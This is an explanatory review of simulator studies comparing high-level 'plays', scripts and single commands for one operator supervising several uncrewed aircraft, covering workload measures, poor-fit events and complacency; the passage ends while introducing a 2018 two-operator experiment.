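# High-level and low-level task delegation in simulations of one operator supervising several uncrewed aircraft

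## What operators delegate, and how the experiments measure the effect

People direct uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) remotely, often from a control station on the ground. When one person directs several UAVs at once, software has to do part of the flying and searching, and the designer of the control station has to decide how much the operator delegates with each command. The operator might order every leg of the flight and every turn of the camera, or might name a whole mission and let the software work out the rest. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tested points along this range in simulators, where each UAV has a steerable camera and sometimes a weapon. They record how often operators succeed, how fast they respond to unexpected events, and how hard they find the work.

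The motive for this research was to reduce the number of people needed to control each aircraft. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) reported that the UAVs then flying over Afghanistan were said to need four to five controllers each, all fully occupied with low-level control of the aircraft and its sensors, often by joystick. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more combat UAVs in a realistic simulation. That would increase the number of aircraft per person at least twentyfold, and one person cannot fly five aircraft by joystick at the same time.

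Work on single-operator control continues. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department will publish the results of the industry challenge behind the software only when the challenge ends. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics Group also says it has demonstrated single-operator control of several UAVs, in Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. A demonstration can show that one person is able to do the job, but researchers have to compare interfaces to find out what size of command helps. Many such comparisons date from the 2000s and 2010s, when people were working with the automation of that time.

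### Supervisory control and the task tree

The operator's job in these studies is supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring automation instead of steering each vehicle by hand. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), divides the job into five roles taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome. Delegation happens at the instructing step, but it also changes the other steps. A short, broad instruction leaves some of the planning to the software, and the operator then has to check the software's plan.

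Suppose a mission's goal is to watch a road for vehicles that stop where they shouldn't. The tasks are getting a UAV to the road, flying along it, searching it with the camera, and following any vehicle that stops. Each task consists of actions such as flying to a waypoint (a point on the map), setting an altitude or turning the camera. The delegation level is the size of the task that the operator hands over in one command, and larger tasks are higher in this hierarchy of goal, tasks and actions.

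| Command | What the operator specifies | What the automation works out |
|---|---|---|
| Action: "Fly to this point" | Every waypoint and camera movement, and their order | How to hold course, speed and altitude on the way |
| Task: "Fly along the road from the bridge to the village" | Which UAV, which stretch of road, and when | The waypoints and turns |
| Goal: "Keep this road under watch" | The road, and perhaps a time limit | Which UAVs to use, how to divide the road, the routes and the camera movements |

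The example follows one in Miller's (2005) *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force about a mission called "Overfly Target". To photograph a target, an aircraft has to take off, fly to the target and take the picture, and the flight to the target is itself a series of flights between waypoints. An operator can delegate a task at any level of this hierarchy. Even at the lowest level, an autopilot flies the aircraft to each waypoint, so the operator is not flying it by hand.

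### Delegation level and authority level

Engineers often speak of a "level of automation" as if it were one quantity, and that hides a distinction on which the experiments depend. The delegation level says how big the task is. The authority level says how far the automation may decide or act without the operator's approval. On the road mission the two combine like this:

| | The automation must ask first | The automation acts, and the operator can override |
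|---|---|---|
| Small task: "Turn the camera to the bridge" | The software shows the new camera angle and waits for a click | The camera turns at once |
| Large task: "Watch the road" | The software draws up routes for the UAVs, and none of them moves until the operator approves | The UAVs set off, and the operator can stop or redirect them |

Sheridan's ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human, mostly describes authority. In the Air Force paper, Miller used seven steps instead: Full, Inform, Override, Approval, Recommend, Monitor and None. Different parts of one mission can have different levels of authority. Software might fly to a target with Full authority but only recommend how to photograph it. Rules of engagement might limit authority to Approval for any task that includes firing a weapon, however large that task is. Miller added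 a separate dimension for resources, since software that commands a squad of UAVs controls more than software that commands one.

Early versions of Miller's system kept authority largely constant. The software could develop any plan within the operator's constraints and then submitted it for approval, sometimes while already carrying it out. Keeping authority constant is useful for research on delegation level because if an experimenter enlarges the task and removes the approval step in the same condition, either change could affect performance.

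### The Playbook

The best-known design for delegation at several levels is the Playbook, which Christopher Miller and colleagues modelled on team sports. A quarterback can call a play by name instead of directing each player's steps, because the team already knows what the play involves. In a UAV control station, a play is a named, prepared command that assigns a whole task, including flight and sensor behaviour, to one or more UAVs.

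For this to work, the operator and the software need the same task tree, which Miller calls a shared task model. A planning program compares the operator's instructions with the model, checks whether they are feasible, and fills in whatever the operator left out. Miller's 2005 paper *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning combat missions. The operator picked a mission type, such as "Airfield Denial", then marked a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" to leave the rest to the planner, or open the part of the mission in which the aircraft fly in and choose, say, a dispersed approach rather than a formation. In extreme cases, five selections were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the operator marked a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reported that no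 plan would work.

The same paper lists five ways to delegate, each with its own duty for whoever receives the instruction. Applied to the road, they are:

- A goal, meaning a state of the world to bring about: "no vehicle stops here unseen". Any means will do, and the software reports if it can't manage it.
- A full or partial plan: "fly east along the road, then back". The software follows the plan whatever comes of it, or reports that it can't.
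- A negative constraint: "stay out of the valley".
- A positive constraint, or stipulation: "pass over the bridge on every lap".
- Priorities, which Miller calls a policy: "the bridge matters more than the village".

Priorities differ from the rest because the operator sets them in advance for situations nobody can list. Miller's example is a battlefield communications network. A commander gives weather requests an importance of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 to a weather request from a particular reconnaissance task, by a particular satellite, to a particular division. The software compares each incoming request with the commander's statements, from the most specific to the most general, and uses the first match to set the request's importance.

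Miller's Playbook prototypes covered only plans and stipulations, so calling a play in the experiments usually doesn't state a goal, even though it looks that way. "Fly an airfield-denial mission" names an activity whose intended result is to put the airfield out of use. Software given only the activity may continue it after it stops serving that purpose. For example, a UAV with a plan to fly along a road will keep following the road when the truck of interest turns off onto a farm track.

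### Why larger tasks might help, and why they might not

The argument for delegating large tasks is mostly that one command replaces several, so the operator has more time to look at camera pictures, answer the radio or direct another aircraft. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, the main journal statement of the Playbook idea, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) expected delegation to improve performance while keeping the operator's workload manageable.

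One worry, however, is that people who hand work over stop following it. Researchers have long suspected that automation weakens situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on. Part of the evidence concerns overreliance. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy, with advice from a program that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct advice made decisions faster and more accurate. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy, especially when it came from the more reliable program, presumably because people had less reason to check it. In another experiment, which Chen and colleagues review, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated fault-finding aid. Neither experiment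 involved calling plays for UAVs, so they make the worry plausible for delegation but do not settle it.

A library of plays also covers only the situations its designers foresaw. Eventually the operator meets a poor-fit event, an unexpected event that no available play handles well, and has to use smaller commands instead. An operator who has used only plays for an hour may be slow with the smaller commands.

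A control station with several delegation levels also gives the operator one more decision before each command, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo accept that involving the operator in decisions about what to automate can add workload. Letting the system decide when to take over tasks instead makes its behaviour harder to predict. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, proposed a station for controlling several vehicles and named workload and the time lost in switching between tasks as the two problems to look for. Miller compared the problem to managing people, where delegating to a badly trained subordinate can cause more work than it saves. At that stage Miller's group had not yet rigorously tested the prototypes in *Delegation Architectures* with operators.

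### What the experimenters measure

Accuracy is the simplest measure, for example the share of targets an operator identifies correctly or the share of missions that succeed. Reaction time is harder to interpret because it depends on when the experimenter stops the clock. A play takes one click, so it will look fast if the clock stops at the click, but it may look slow if the clock stops when the camera is on the truck.

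Accuracy and speed on the main task can stay level even when the operator is working much harder, so experimenters add a secondary task, a lower-priority job such as answering radio messages. Attention is limited, so if operators put the main task first, the secondary task gets whatever is left, and better performance on it suggests that the main task has become less demanding. In one experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report, participants handled a UAV, a ground vehicle and a stream of messages while watching a map for changes in its icons. They noticed more of the changes when software took over identifying the UAV's targets. The researchers interpreted the map score as a measure of awareness, but it could equally reflect spare attention, and a single score can't separate the two.

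A secondary task can also miss a real difference. According to multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources (summarised in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025). For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. So a spoken secondary task may show little change even when an interface frees the operator's eyes.

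The usual way to find out how hard the work felt is to ask. NASA-TLX is a questionnaire in which operators rate the workload they experienced on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Its developers, Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings from 16 experiments. In the original version each participant also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributes more to workload as that person understands it. The number of times a scale wins is its weight $w_i$, and with ratings $r_i$ from 0 to 100 the overall score is

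$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

The weights can determine whether overall workload rises or falls. Suppose plays lower an operator's time-pressure rating by 30 points but raise the frustration rating by 30, because the software keeps doing something slightly wrong. If time pressure has a weight of 5 and frustration a weight of 1, overall workload falls by 8 points, but it rises by 8 if those two weights are swapped. Many researchers skip the weighting and take the plain average, which wouldn't change in this example.

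NASA-TLX scores and performance can disagree even when both are measured well. For example, Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, notes that people may perform a difficult task well but with an unacceptably high workload. Watching a screen on which almost nothing happens can also be very tiring, which matters for operators whose plays leave them little to do but watch. Ratings of a task also shift with what the person did just before it, which may bias comparisons when each operator tries several interfaces in a row.

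Researchers disagree about how far to trust the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Hart surveyed 550 studies and judged it reliably sensitive to the changes experimenters care about. Babaei and colleagues tested it alongside a newer questionnaire on an ordinary computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either responded well to differences that matter to designers. Their task wasn't UAV control, but the result is a reason not to treat equal NASA-TLX scores as proof of equal workload. A difference in scores is more convincing when performance on a secondary task shows a corresponding difference.

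### The RoboFlag experiments

The hypothesis that researchers later tested with UAVs came largely from experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people supervise up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoint control or both. In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, operators performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but they reported a slightly higher workload. Furukawa (2005), in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, treated this as a trade-off between flexibility and mental workload. The third experiment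 compared eight interfaces and found that the flexible ones were better with four robots but had no advantage with eight. This result fits the theory poorly, since operators most need help with larger teams. The second experiment supports giving operators a choice of levels, which does not imply that high-level commands are better than low-level ones. Later work, beginning with a 2009 experiment in a US Army simulator called MUSIM, tested the levels with people supervising UAVs.

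## Single commands, scripts and plays in the US Army simulator

In 2009, Lisa Fern and Jay Shively presented the most direct experimental comparison of delegation levels, *A Comparison of Varying Levels of Automation on the Supervisory Control of Multiple UASs* (a UAS is a UAV together with its control equipment). Operators supervised several simulated UAVs and attacked targets on the ground. At the lowest level they used single commands, which Fern and Shively called "Tools", such as arming a missile. At the middle level they had scripts that each bundled a few of these actions, and at the highest level they had plays that each covered a whole task.

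### The simulator

The experiment ran in the Multiple UAV Simulator (MUSIM), a control station that the US Army developed for research. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulator in detail as set up for a later experiment with pairs of operators, so some features may have been different in 2009.

The operator works at one 30-inch screen. The left half has an overhead map, a panel of menus for weapons and plays, and a chat window. The right half has the camera pictures, with a large window for the camera the operator is steering and smaller windows for the other aircraft. To direct a UAV without plays, the operator uses the mouse to place a single waypoint for it to circle, or a series of waypoints for it to fly through. The flight model simulates up to five fixed-wing UAVs, each with a fixed speed and altitude that the operator never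 has to choose. Most of the manual work therefore involves routes, cameras and weapons.

Each camera can turn all the way round at 60 degrees per second, so it takes three seconds to look behind the aircraft. The zoom narrows the view from 16 degrees to 2, which from two kilometres away reduces the width of ground in view from about 560 metres to about 70. An operator who zooms in to see whether a truck carries a gun loses sight of the streets around it, and meanwhile something may appear in one of the other windows.

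The operator steers the camera with a SpaceExplorer, a desktop controller that moves in six degrees of freedom and has buttons for marking a vehicle, tracking it automatically, turning on the laser and firing. In the 2018 set-up, an operator attacking without plays had to move between a menu and the controller three times. The operator readied the laser in the menu, turned it on with a controller button, readied the missile in the menu, and fired with another button. Neither the laser nor the missile would work if the camera had lost its automatic lock on the vehicle.

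### An attack in six, four or two commands

*M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* (Shively and Sadler, 2020), a talk on how groups of operators could share fleets of aircraft, lists the commands for attacking a target at each level of the earlier experiment. In the attack, one UAV shines a laser on the target, which operators call "lasing" it, and a second UAV carries the missile.

| Action | Single commands | "Lase" script | "Prosecute Target" play |
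|---|---|---|---|
| Arm the laser | Operator | Script | Play |
| Lase the target | Operator | Script | Play |
| Send the coordinates to the armed UAV | Operator | Script | Play |
| Switch to the armed UAV | Operator | Operator | Play |
| Arm the missile | Operator | Operator | Play |
| Fire | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Commands the operator gives, including the choice of script or play | 6 | 4 | 2 |

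The script replaces three of an attack's six commands with one selection, so the operator gives four commands. The play replaces five with one, so the operator gives two. In general, if an attack has $n$ actions and one command bundles $k$ of them, the operator gives $n-k+1$ commands. Ten attacks take 60 single commands, 40 commands with the script or 20 with the play.

At all three levels, the operator decides whether to fire, so the experiment held the most important part of the authority level constant, but not all of it. An operator giving single commands can look at the picture after each one and may notice that the laser is on the wrong truck before sending the coordinates. The play runs through those actions without stopping, so the firing command is the operator's last chance to catch the mistake.

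The number of commands is only a rough guide to the effort saved, partly because some commands are more demanding than others. With the "Lase" script, the operator still has to switch from one aircraft to the other, while the play makes the switch automatically. Fern and Draper's group cite earlier research in which switching between sources of information disrupted operators' performance, so removing that one command might help more than removing two menu clicks.

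Judgement also takes the same time with all three methods. Suppose each command takes two seconds and the operator takes ten seconds to check that the vehicle is a legitimate target. The attack would take 22 seconds with single commands, 18 with the script and 14 with the play. The play would remove two thirds of the commands but only a little over a third of the time.

"Prosecute Target", the highest level in the attack example, is also a fairly small play. It covers one task for two aircraft rather than a whole mission. Shively and Sadler give a larger example for troops who have come under fire, in which a Predator watches over the troops and looks for escape routes, a smaller Shadow provides a picture of the surroundings, and a Fire Scout helicopter drops medical supplies. Plays with the same name can also differ in size. In the later two-operator experiment, the operator running "Prosecute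 Target" had to switch on the laser as well as fire.

### Faster attacks and lower workload

Fern and Shively timed target acquisition (finding a target and getting a camera onto it) and target prosecution (attacking it). They also measured operators' accuracy on a secondary task and collected NASA-TLX workload ratings. With plays, operators acquired and prosecuted targets faster, were more accurate on the secondary task, and rated their workload lower than with single commands or scripts.

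These results appear as bar charts in slides from NASA. Shively and Sadler's talk has the same charts, so the two presentations count as one piece of evidence. The slides show the direction of each difference but not the exact values, the number of operators or any statistical tests, so the size and reliability of the advantage can't be judged from them. Fern and colleagues, whose group included both of the original experimenters, also count the 2009 study among those in which Playbook improved mission performance and reduced workload.

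The shorter prosecution time is the least surprising of these results, since two commands should take less time than six unless the software is slow. The faster acquisition is more informative. The attack sequence begins only after the operator has found a target, so "Prosecute Target" can't have shortened the search directly.

One possible explanation is that other plays had already pointed the cameras at useful places. The later version of MUSIM had a "Surveillance" play, which made UAVs circle a location with their cameras on it, and a "Route Recon" play, which flew them around a road while their cameras swept along it. An operator using plays like these may find a truck sooner because a camera is already pointing at it. The other explanation is that operators had more time to look at the pictures, and the two can't be distinguished by acquisition time alone.

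The secondary task scores and the workload ratings both suggest that plays left operators with spare attention, which is stronger evidence than either measure alone. But if the secondary task used the same camera pictures as the main one, better camera positions could have raised the secondary score without freeing any attention. The workload chart's axis ends at 5, whereas the original NASA-TLX score runs to 100, so its bars can't be compared directly with scores from other experiments.

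For the main task, the charts show only how long operators took, not how often they attacked the wrong vehicle. This matters because people often gain speed by checking less, and a play that saves eight seconds is not worth using if it makes a wrong attack more likely.

The slide captions also rank plays first but don't rank scripts against single commands. That ranking would help explain why plays did best. If scripts were about halfway between single commands and plays, the number of commands would be a plausible cause. If scripts did no better than single commands, the advantage would more likely come from something only plays did, such as switching between aircraft for the operator.

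A few seconds per attack may sound trivial, but they can affect how many aircraft one person can handle. Shively and Sadler treat that number as depending on neglect time (how long a vehicle can go without attention), service time (how long the operator spends on it when it needs attention) and how the demands are distributed. They list Playbook among the influences on service time. A common rough estimate of the number of vehicles is

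$$N \approx \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{service time}} + 1$$

If each UAV can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise about four. Cutting the 20 seconds to 12 raises that to six. The estimate assumes that the UAVs need attention one after another, but several targets can appear at once. The 2009 charts compare sizes of command, not sizes of fleet, so a gain in the number of aircraft is only an inference from the faster attacks.

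### A play built for the task

This experiment is hard to generalise from, mainly because the play matched the task so closely. The experimenters timed attacks on targets, and operators at the highest level had a play for attacking targets, which is close to the best case for delegating a large task. Single commands have no such advantage, since an operator can combine them for many different jobs.

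A small change to the job can reverse the ranking of single commands, scripts and plays. Suppose the operator only has to mark a truck with a laser so that another unit can attack it. Single commands take two steps, arming the laser and lasing the target. The "Lase" script takes one, although it also sends unneeded coordinates. "Prosecute Target" is now the wrong command because it goes on to arm a missile, so the operator would have to interrupt it or avoid using it.

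Fern and colleagues similarly concluded from the later MUSIM experiment that the benefit of Playbook depended on how well the available plays suited the work. They expected plays to help most when operators regularly repeat similar tasks. Where tasks change often, they thought a small set of plays would probably fit poorly and operators would need an easy way to modify them.

The 2009 result is still realistic, because designers of real control stations also write plays for the tasks they expect, and watching a road or following a convoy often comes up. In flight demonstrations in California in April 2009 and May 2011, one operator used plays to direct a mixture of real and virtual vehicles, but NASA describes these as tests of the concept and of particular plays, not as comparisons with scripts or single commands.

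Whether plays are worth having depends on how often they fit and on what happens when they don't. Let $f$ be the share of events that a play fits, $g$ the time it saves on each of those, and $l$ the time lost on each of the others, for example because the operator first tries the wrong play. Plays save time overall if

$$f g > (1-f)\,l, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad f > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a play saves 8 seconds when it fits and loses 24 when it doesn't, it has to fit more than 75% of events to save time overall. The threshold may need to be higher, since a delay could do the most harm in the unusual events that the play doesn't fit. Fern and Shively's results indicate that $g$, the time saved, is positive when a play fits well. They don't establish $l$, the time lost when a play fits poorly, and measuring it requires poor-fit events.

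## When no available play fits the event

In *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation* (2010), Tyler Shaw and colleagues had operators supervise three simulated UAVs, comparing three levels of delegation at two task loads. During the mission, an unexpected event occurred that operators could handle only by taking manual control. Operators performed best overall, and responded fastest to the event, when they had the highest delegation level and could still revert to manual control.

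In the RoboFlag experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues used "manual control" to mean placing waypoints rather than flying an aircraft with a stick.

The 2009 experiment gave no estimate of $l$, the time that plays lose on each event they don't fit. In Shaw's study, the fastest responses came from operators who had plays, so $l$ was apparently zero or negative for this event, although many researchers had expected $l$ to be clearly positive. If that were true of every poor-fit event, plays would be worth having no matter how rarely they fitted. One event can't establish that, because poor-fit events vary widely.

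### Kinds of poor fit

Christopher Miller's group studied what happens in "non-optimal play environments", where either no play exists for what the operator needs or the only available plays fit poorly. The US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate sponsored the research, and the group published a taxonomy of these environments in 2011.

Suppose an operator has plays for circling a location, searching a road and attacking a vehicle. A ground unit asks for a UAV to keep just ahead of a boat drifting down a river. None of the plays covers this, so the operator has to place waypoints and move them as the boat drifts.

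A poorly fitting play is harder to recognise. Suppose a UAV is circling a village when smoke drifts over one side of it. The play still runs as designed, but the camera shows only smoke for half of every lap. The operator could drop the play and fly the UAV back and forth on the clear side, which takes constant attention, or keep the play and get half the pictures with no effort. If the other two UAVs are busy, keeping the play may well be the better choice. Such events are therefore harder to score, because an operator who is slow to abandon a play may have good reasons. Shaw's event avoided this problem because only manual control would work.

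Equipment failures can also make a good play fit badly. In 2007, Freedy and colleagues planned to insert three contingencies into a mission with two ground robots and a helicopter: an obstacle in the road, a mechanical failure and a loss of communication. If one UAV's camera jams, a surveillance play fits that aircraft poorly but still fits one with a working camera. If the radio link fails, manual control doesn't help because the operator's commands don't reach the aircraft. A play that is already running, even a mediocre one, is then better than a set of single commands that the aircraft has finished carrying out.

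### Four ways that plays might slow the operator down

Miller's group was interested in four possible costs when plays don't fit: complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias. They would affect different parts of the response. Sherry (2025), a presentation on how operators intervene when automation gets into difficulty, divides response time into detection, reaction and machine response:

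$$T = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{reaction}} + T_{\text{machine}}$$

Detection here includes observing the situation, making sense of it and deciding what to do. Reaction is the time the operator takes to act on the decision, and machine response is the time the aircraft takes to carry out the command. Applied to the boat on the river, the four costs might look like this:

| Possible cost | What the operator does | Where the time goes |
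|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Stops looking at pictures from a UAV that is running a play, and misses the boat | Detection |
| Expectation | Sees the boat, then searches the menu for a play because there has always been one | Detection |
| Loss of training | Decides to use waypoints, but fumbles because of lack of practice | Reaction |
| Automation bias | Calls the road-search play because the station offers it, and sends the UAV the wrong way | All three, since the operator has to start again |

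Shaw's result means that plays sped up responses more than these four drawbacks together slowed them, not that the drawbacks had no effect. An operator might lose three seconds searching the menu and still finish first because they saw the event eight seconds earlier.

The 2011 work by Miller's group included three experiments on some of the conditions in its taxonomy. Shaw's experiment may well be one of the three, since Miller co-authored it and it tested the same kind of situation a year earlier. IxDF's *David Musliner*, an online list of his publications, includes another 2011 conference paper, on performance, complacency and bias under non-optimal conditions. Five of its seven authors also co-wrote Shaw's paper. Because these papers overlap so much, they amount to one research programme, and counting each as a separate confirmation would overstate the evidence.

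### Complacency and freed attention

Complacency was a reasonable concern. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, concludes that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Supervising three UAVs while plays run some of them meets these conditions. According to the review, both experts and beginners become complacent, simple practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

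Experiments on other kinds of supervisory control also suggested that operators would be slow to return to manual control. In one comparison of automated aids, people performed better and had a lower workload with an aid, but those who had used the most highly automated one then had trouble doing the task manually. By analogy, Shaw's operators with the highest delegation level should have been the slowest.

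Miller and Parasuraman had instead predicted that the benefits of flexible delegation would include better situation awareness. The usual explanation is that plays free up attention, which operators then use to watch for unexpected events.

Both predictions start from a point Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency*, that people mostly can't be aware of everything automation is doing, and why, if it is to save them mental work. An operator who calls a play shifts attention from the waypoints to something else. Suppose an operator using single commands spends 40 seconds of each minute on the map and 20 on the camera pictures, and plays change this to 10 and 50. The operator is then likely to notice a boat in the pictures sooner, but could take much longer to notice a UAV straying off its route, which only the map shows.

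This suggests that plays should help operators notice events in the world but make them slower to notice faults in the plays themselves. In a poor-fit event, the play usually does what its designers intended, but the operator needs something else. Much of the research on complacency and bias concerns automation that fails or gives wrong advice. Shaw's finding is therefore compatible with that research, and it isn't evidence that operators monitor their plays closely.

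In Sherry's example of the harder case, the sensors that measure an aircraft's airspeed freeze intermittently and disagree, so the autopilot disconnects and hands control to pilots who are receiving streams of error messages and don't know what is happening. The automation determines when the handover occurs, often at a bad time, and the pilots' instruments are also unreliable. An operator who sees a drifting boat and decides to place some waypoints has a much easier job, because the aircraft are working and the operator knows why the play doesn't fit.

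As in the 2009 experiment, plays could also have shortened response times by putting the aircraft closer to the event. Suppose operators using single commands take 14 seconds to detect an event and 8 to give the commands, then wait 14 for the UAV to arrive, for a total of 36. If plays free attention, detection might drop to 8 seconds and the total to 30. The total would also drop to 30 if detection still took 14 seconds but a play had already brought the UAV close enough to arrive in 8.

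There are several ways to test between the two explanations:

- Record when the operator first looks at the event, with an eye tracker, and when the operator gives the first command. An attention effect should appear in the time before the first look.
- Put every UAV at the same distance from the event when it begins. If the advantage of plays disappears, it came from the aircraft's position.
- Compare the advantage at low and high task load. An operator with little to do has attention to spare even without plays, so freed attention should matter more when the load is high. A UAV that happens to be nearby is nearby at either load.
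- Show the same event on the map for some operators and in the camera pictures for others. If plays move attention from one to the other, their advantage should shrink or reverse on the map.

Shaw's experiment included two task loads, which allowed a comparison between them. The faster overall response gives the attention explanation only moderate support.

### More powerful commands or more choice

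The operators who did best in Shaw's experiment had two advantages, a high delegation level and the freedom to drop to manual control. If each higher level came on top of the lower ones, they also had the most levels to choose from. A comparison with operators at a lower level would then mix the effect of bigger commands with the effect of more choice. Separating them takes several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
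|---|---|
| Plays and manual control against manual control only | The value of adding plays |
| Plays and manual control against plays only | The value of keeping manual control |
| Plays and manual control against scripts and manual control | The value of a bigger command when the number of levels stays the same |

In the second RoboFlag experiment, operators did best when they had both plays and waypoints. This supports giving operators a choice, but the evidence comes only from a game of capture the flag. Shaw's unexpected event required manual control, so a comparison with operators who had only plays would be pointless, because they could not have dealt with it. The informative comparison is between operators who could all take manual control and differed only in how much each of their other commands delegated.

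A record of which commands operators used would also help. If operators with every level available called plays almost all the time until the surprise, extra choice can't explain much of their advantage on routine work, but it might explain a lot if they moved between levels throughout.

Whatever the cause, the result supports keeping the small commands in the control station. In *Human Autonomy Integration*, a 2015 NASA presentation, Shively argues that people should move between levels of automation as the situation requires, instead of designers fixing one level in advance. Shively's example is package delivery by several UAVs, which could all be at different levels at the same time. One command might re-route aircraft around high winds, another might change a single delivery point, and a "nudge" might move an aircraft 25 feet to the left before it drops its package. Direct manual control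 is for situations outside normal operation.

When a play fits an event poorly, a nudge lets the operator correct the task without ending it. In the smoke example, an operator who could shift the UAV's circle a few hundred metres towards the clear side would get better pictures and keep most of the play's benefit. Operators who can choose only between an unmodified play and full manual control have to give up all of the play's help to fix a small fault.

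How well manual control works also depends on its design. Shively describes a NASA experiment in which UAV pilots responded to instructions from air traffic control using one of three interfaces: waypoints only, an autopilot panel for quick inputs, or stick and throttle. Pilots with only waypoints did significantly worse on every part of the response measured, and pilots with the other two interfaces complied significantly sooner. Both the autopilot panel and the stick let a pilot change the aircraft's course directly, while waypoint control requires editing a route. An operator who reverts from a play to waypoints might therefore respond slowly even if they notice the event immediately.

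Changing modes can take time as well. Shively's examples of poor design include a UAV control station on which turning on the autopilot took 22 keystrokes. At two keystrokes a second, that takes 11 seconds. A similar delay in turning the automation off could cancel the whole benefit of noticing an event early, so the time lost on poor-fit events, $l$, depends on the control station as well as the operator's habits.

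### What one surprise can show

After the first unexpected event, operators know that the experimenters may introduce another, and they are likely to watch more closely and keep the manual controls in mind. Each operator therefore provides only one good measurement of the response to a surprise, but can attack dozens of routine targets in a session.

One measurement per person is enough to compare groups, but only with many people. Suppose plays make the response 6 seconds faster, each person's response times vary from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 11 seconds, and lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level would then require about 64 operators in each group. If each operator could face ten such events without learning to expect them, averaging would remove most of the momentary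 variation, and about 17 per group would be enough.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If 20 operators each face one surprise and all of them notice it, the true rate of missed events could still be almost 14% (at 95% confidence), which would be serious for an operator supervising armed aircraft.

Average response times can hide such failures. Sherry compares the time an operator needs to deal with a problem with the time available before it becomes a hazard. Suppose operators have 60 seconds. In one group, 19 operators respond in 20 seconds and one takes 100, for an average of 24. In another group, everyone takes 25. The first group is faster on average, but only that group has an operator who responds too late. For safety, the share of operators who respond in time is more useful than the average.

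If all operators face the same event, adding more of them doesn't show whether the result applies to other events. Testing a thousand people with the same boat on the same camera would measure responses to that boat precisely but reveal little about responses to a jammed camera or a UAV off its route. A better design would give each operator one surprise but divide several different surprises among the operators. The experimenter could then check whether the advantage of plays holds across kinds of poor fit or depends on one of them.

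Sadler, Lachter and colleagues (2024) later ran an exploratory simulation at NASA in which an operator supervised several small UAVs watching a wildfire, with or without a software assistant, and dealt with contingencies of low or high complexity. The assistant was not a set of plays, so the study doesn't repeat Shaw's comparison. The same design would suit a study of plays, though, because help that works in a simple contingency may hinder the operator in a complex one.

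Researchers also can't learn much from a single session about how manual skills fade. Someone who learned the manual controls that morning still remembers them after an hour of calling plays, but an operator who has relied on plays for six months might not. To measure that, researchers would have to give operators an unexpected event that no play fits after they had used plays for weeks, preferably with some of them practising manual control in the meantime.

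The choice of participants also makes it less certain that laboratory results apply to real control stations. Jamieson and Skraaning raise this objection to a 2014 meta-analysis of automation research by Onnasch and colleagues. Only four of its 18 studies included anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. Professional operators may know the manual controls far better than students, which would make it easier to revert to them. But they may also have seen a play work correctly hundreds of times, and evidence of complacency among experts suggests that experience won't fully protect them from it.

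## Pairs of operators sharing three or five aircraft

Fern and colleagues tested plays with pairs of operators who shared a small fleet, in an experiment NASA published in 2018. Six pairs flew missions in MUSIM, the Army simulator from the 2009 study, under manual control, with camera-management functions (sensor aids), or with three plays. The sessions may have taken place well before 2018, since *Tools and techniques for MOMU (multiple operator multiple UAV) environments* (Oron-Gilad, Porat and colleagues, 2011) had already described tools from the same US-Israeli collaboration.

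### The mission and the three control modes

Each mission lasted eight minutes. One operator watched the entrance of a building in a dense city, and the other watched a stretch of suburban road. Thirty civilian vehicles and six to eight military Humvees appeared, and two to four of the Humvees suddenly acquired a gun, which made them high-value targets. Six chat messages also arrived, so something happened about every 11 seconds.

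The operators had four tasks, in this order of priority: attack the high-value targets, track the Humvees, mark the civilian vehicles, and answer the chat messages. Marking meant centring a camera on a vehicle and pressing a button. Tracking meant keeping a camera locked on a Humvee until it stopped or acquired a gun. Before attacking, the operator had to find the target with a second UAV's camera to confirm what it was, so every attack needed two aircraft. The pair had three UAVs in half the missions and five in the rest.

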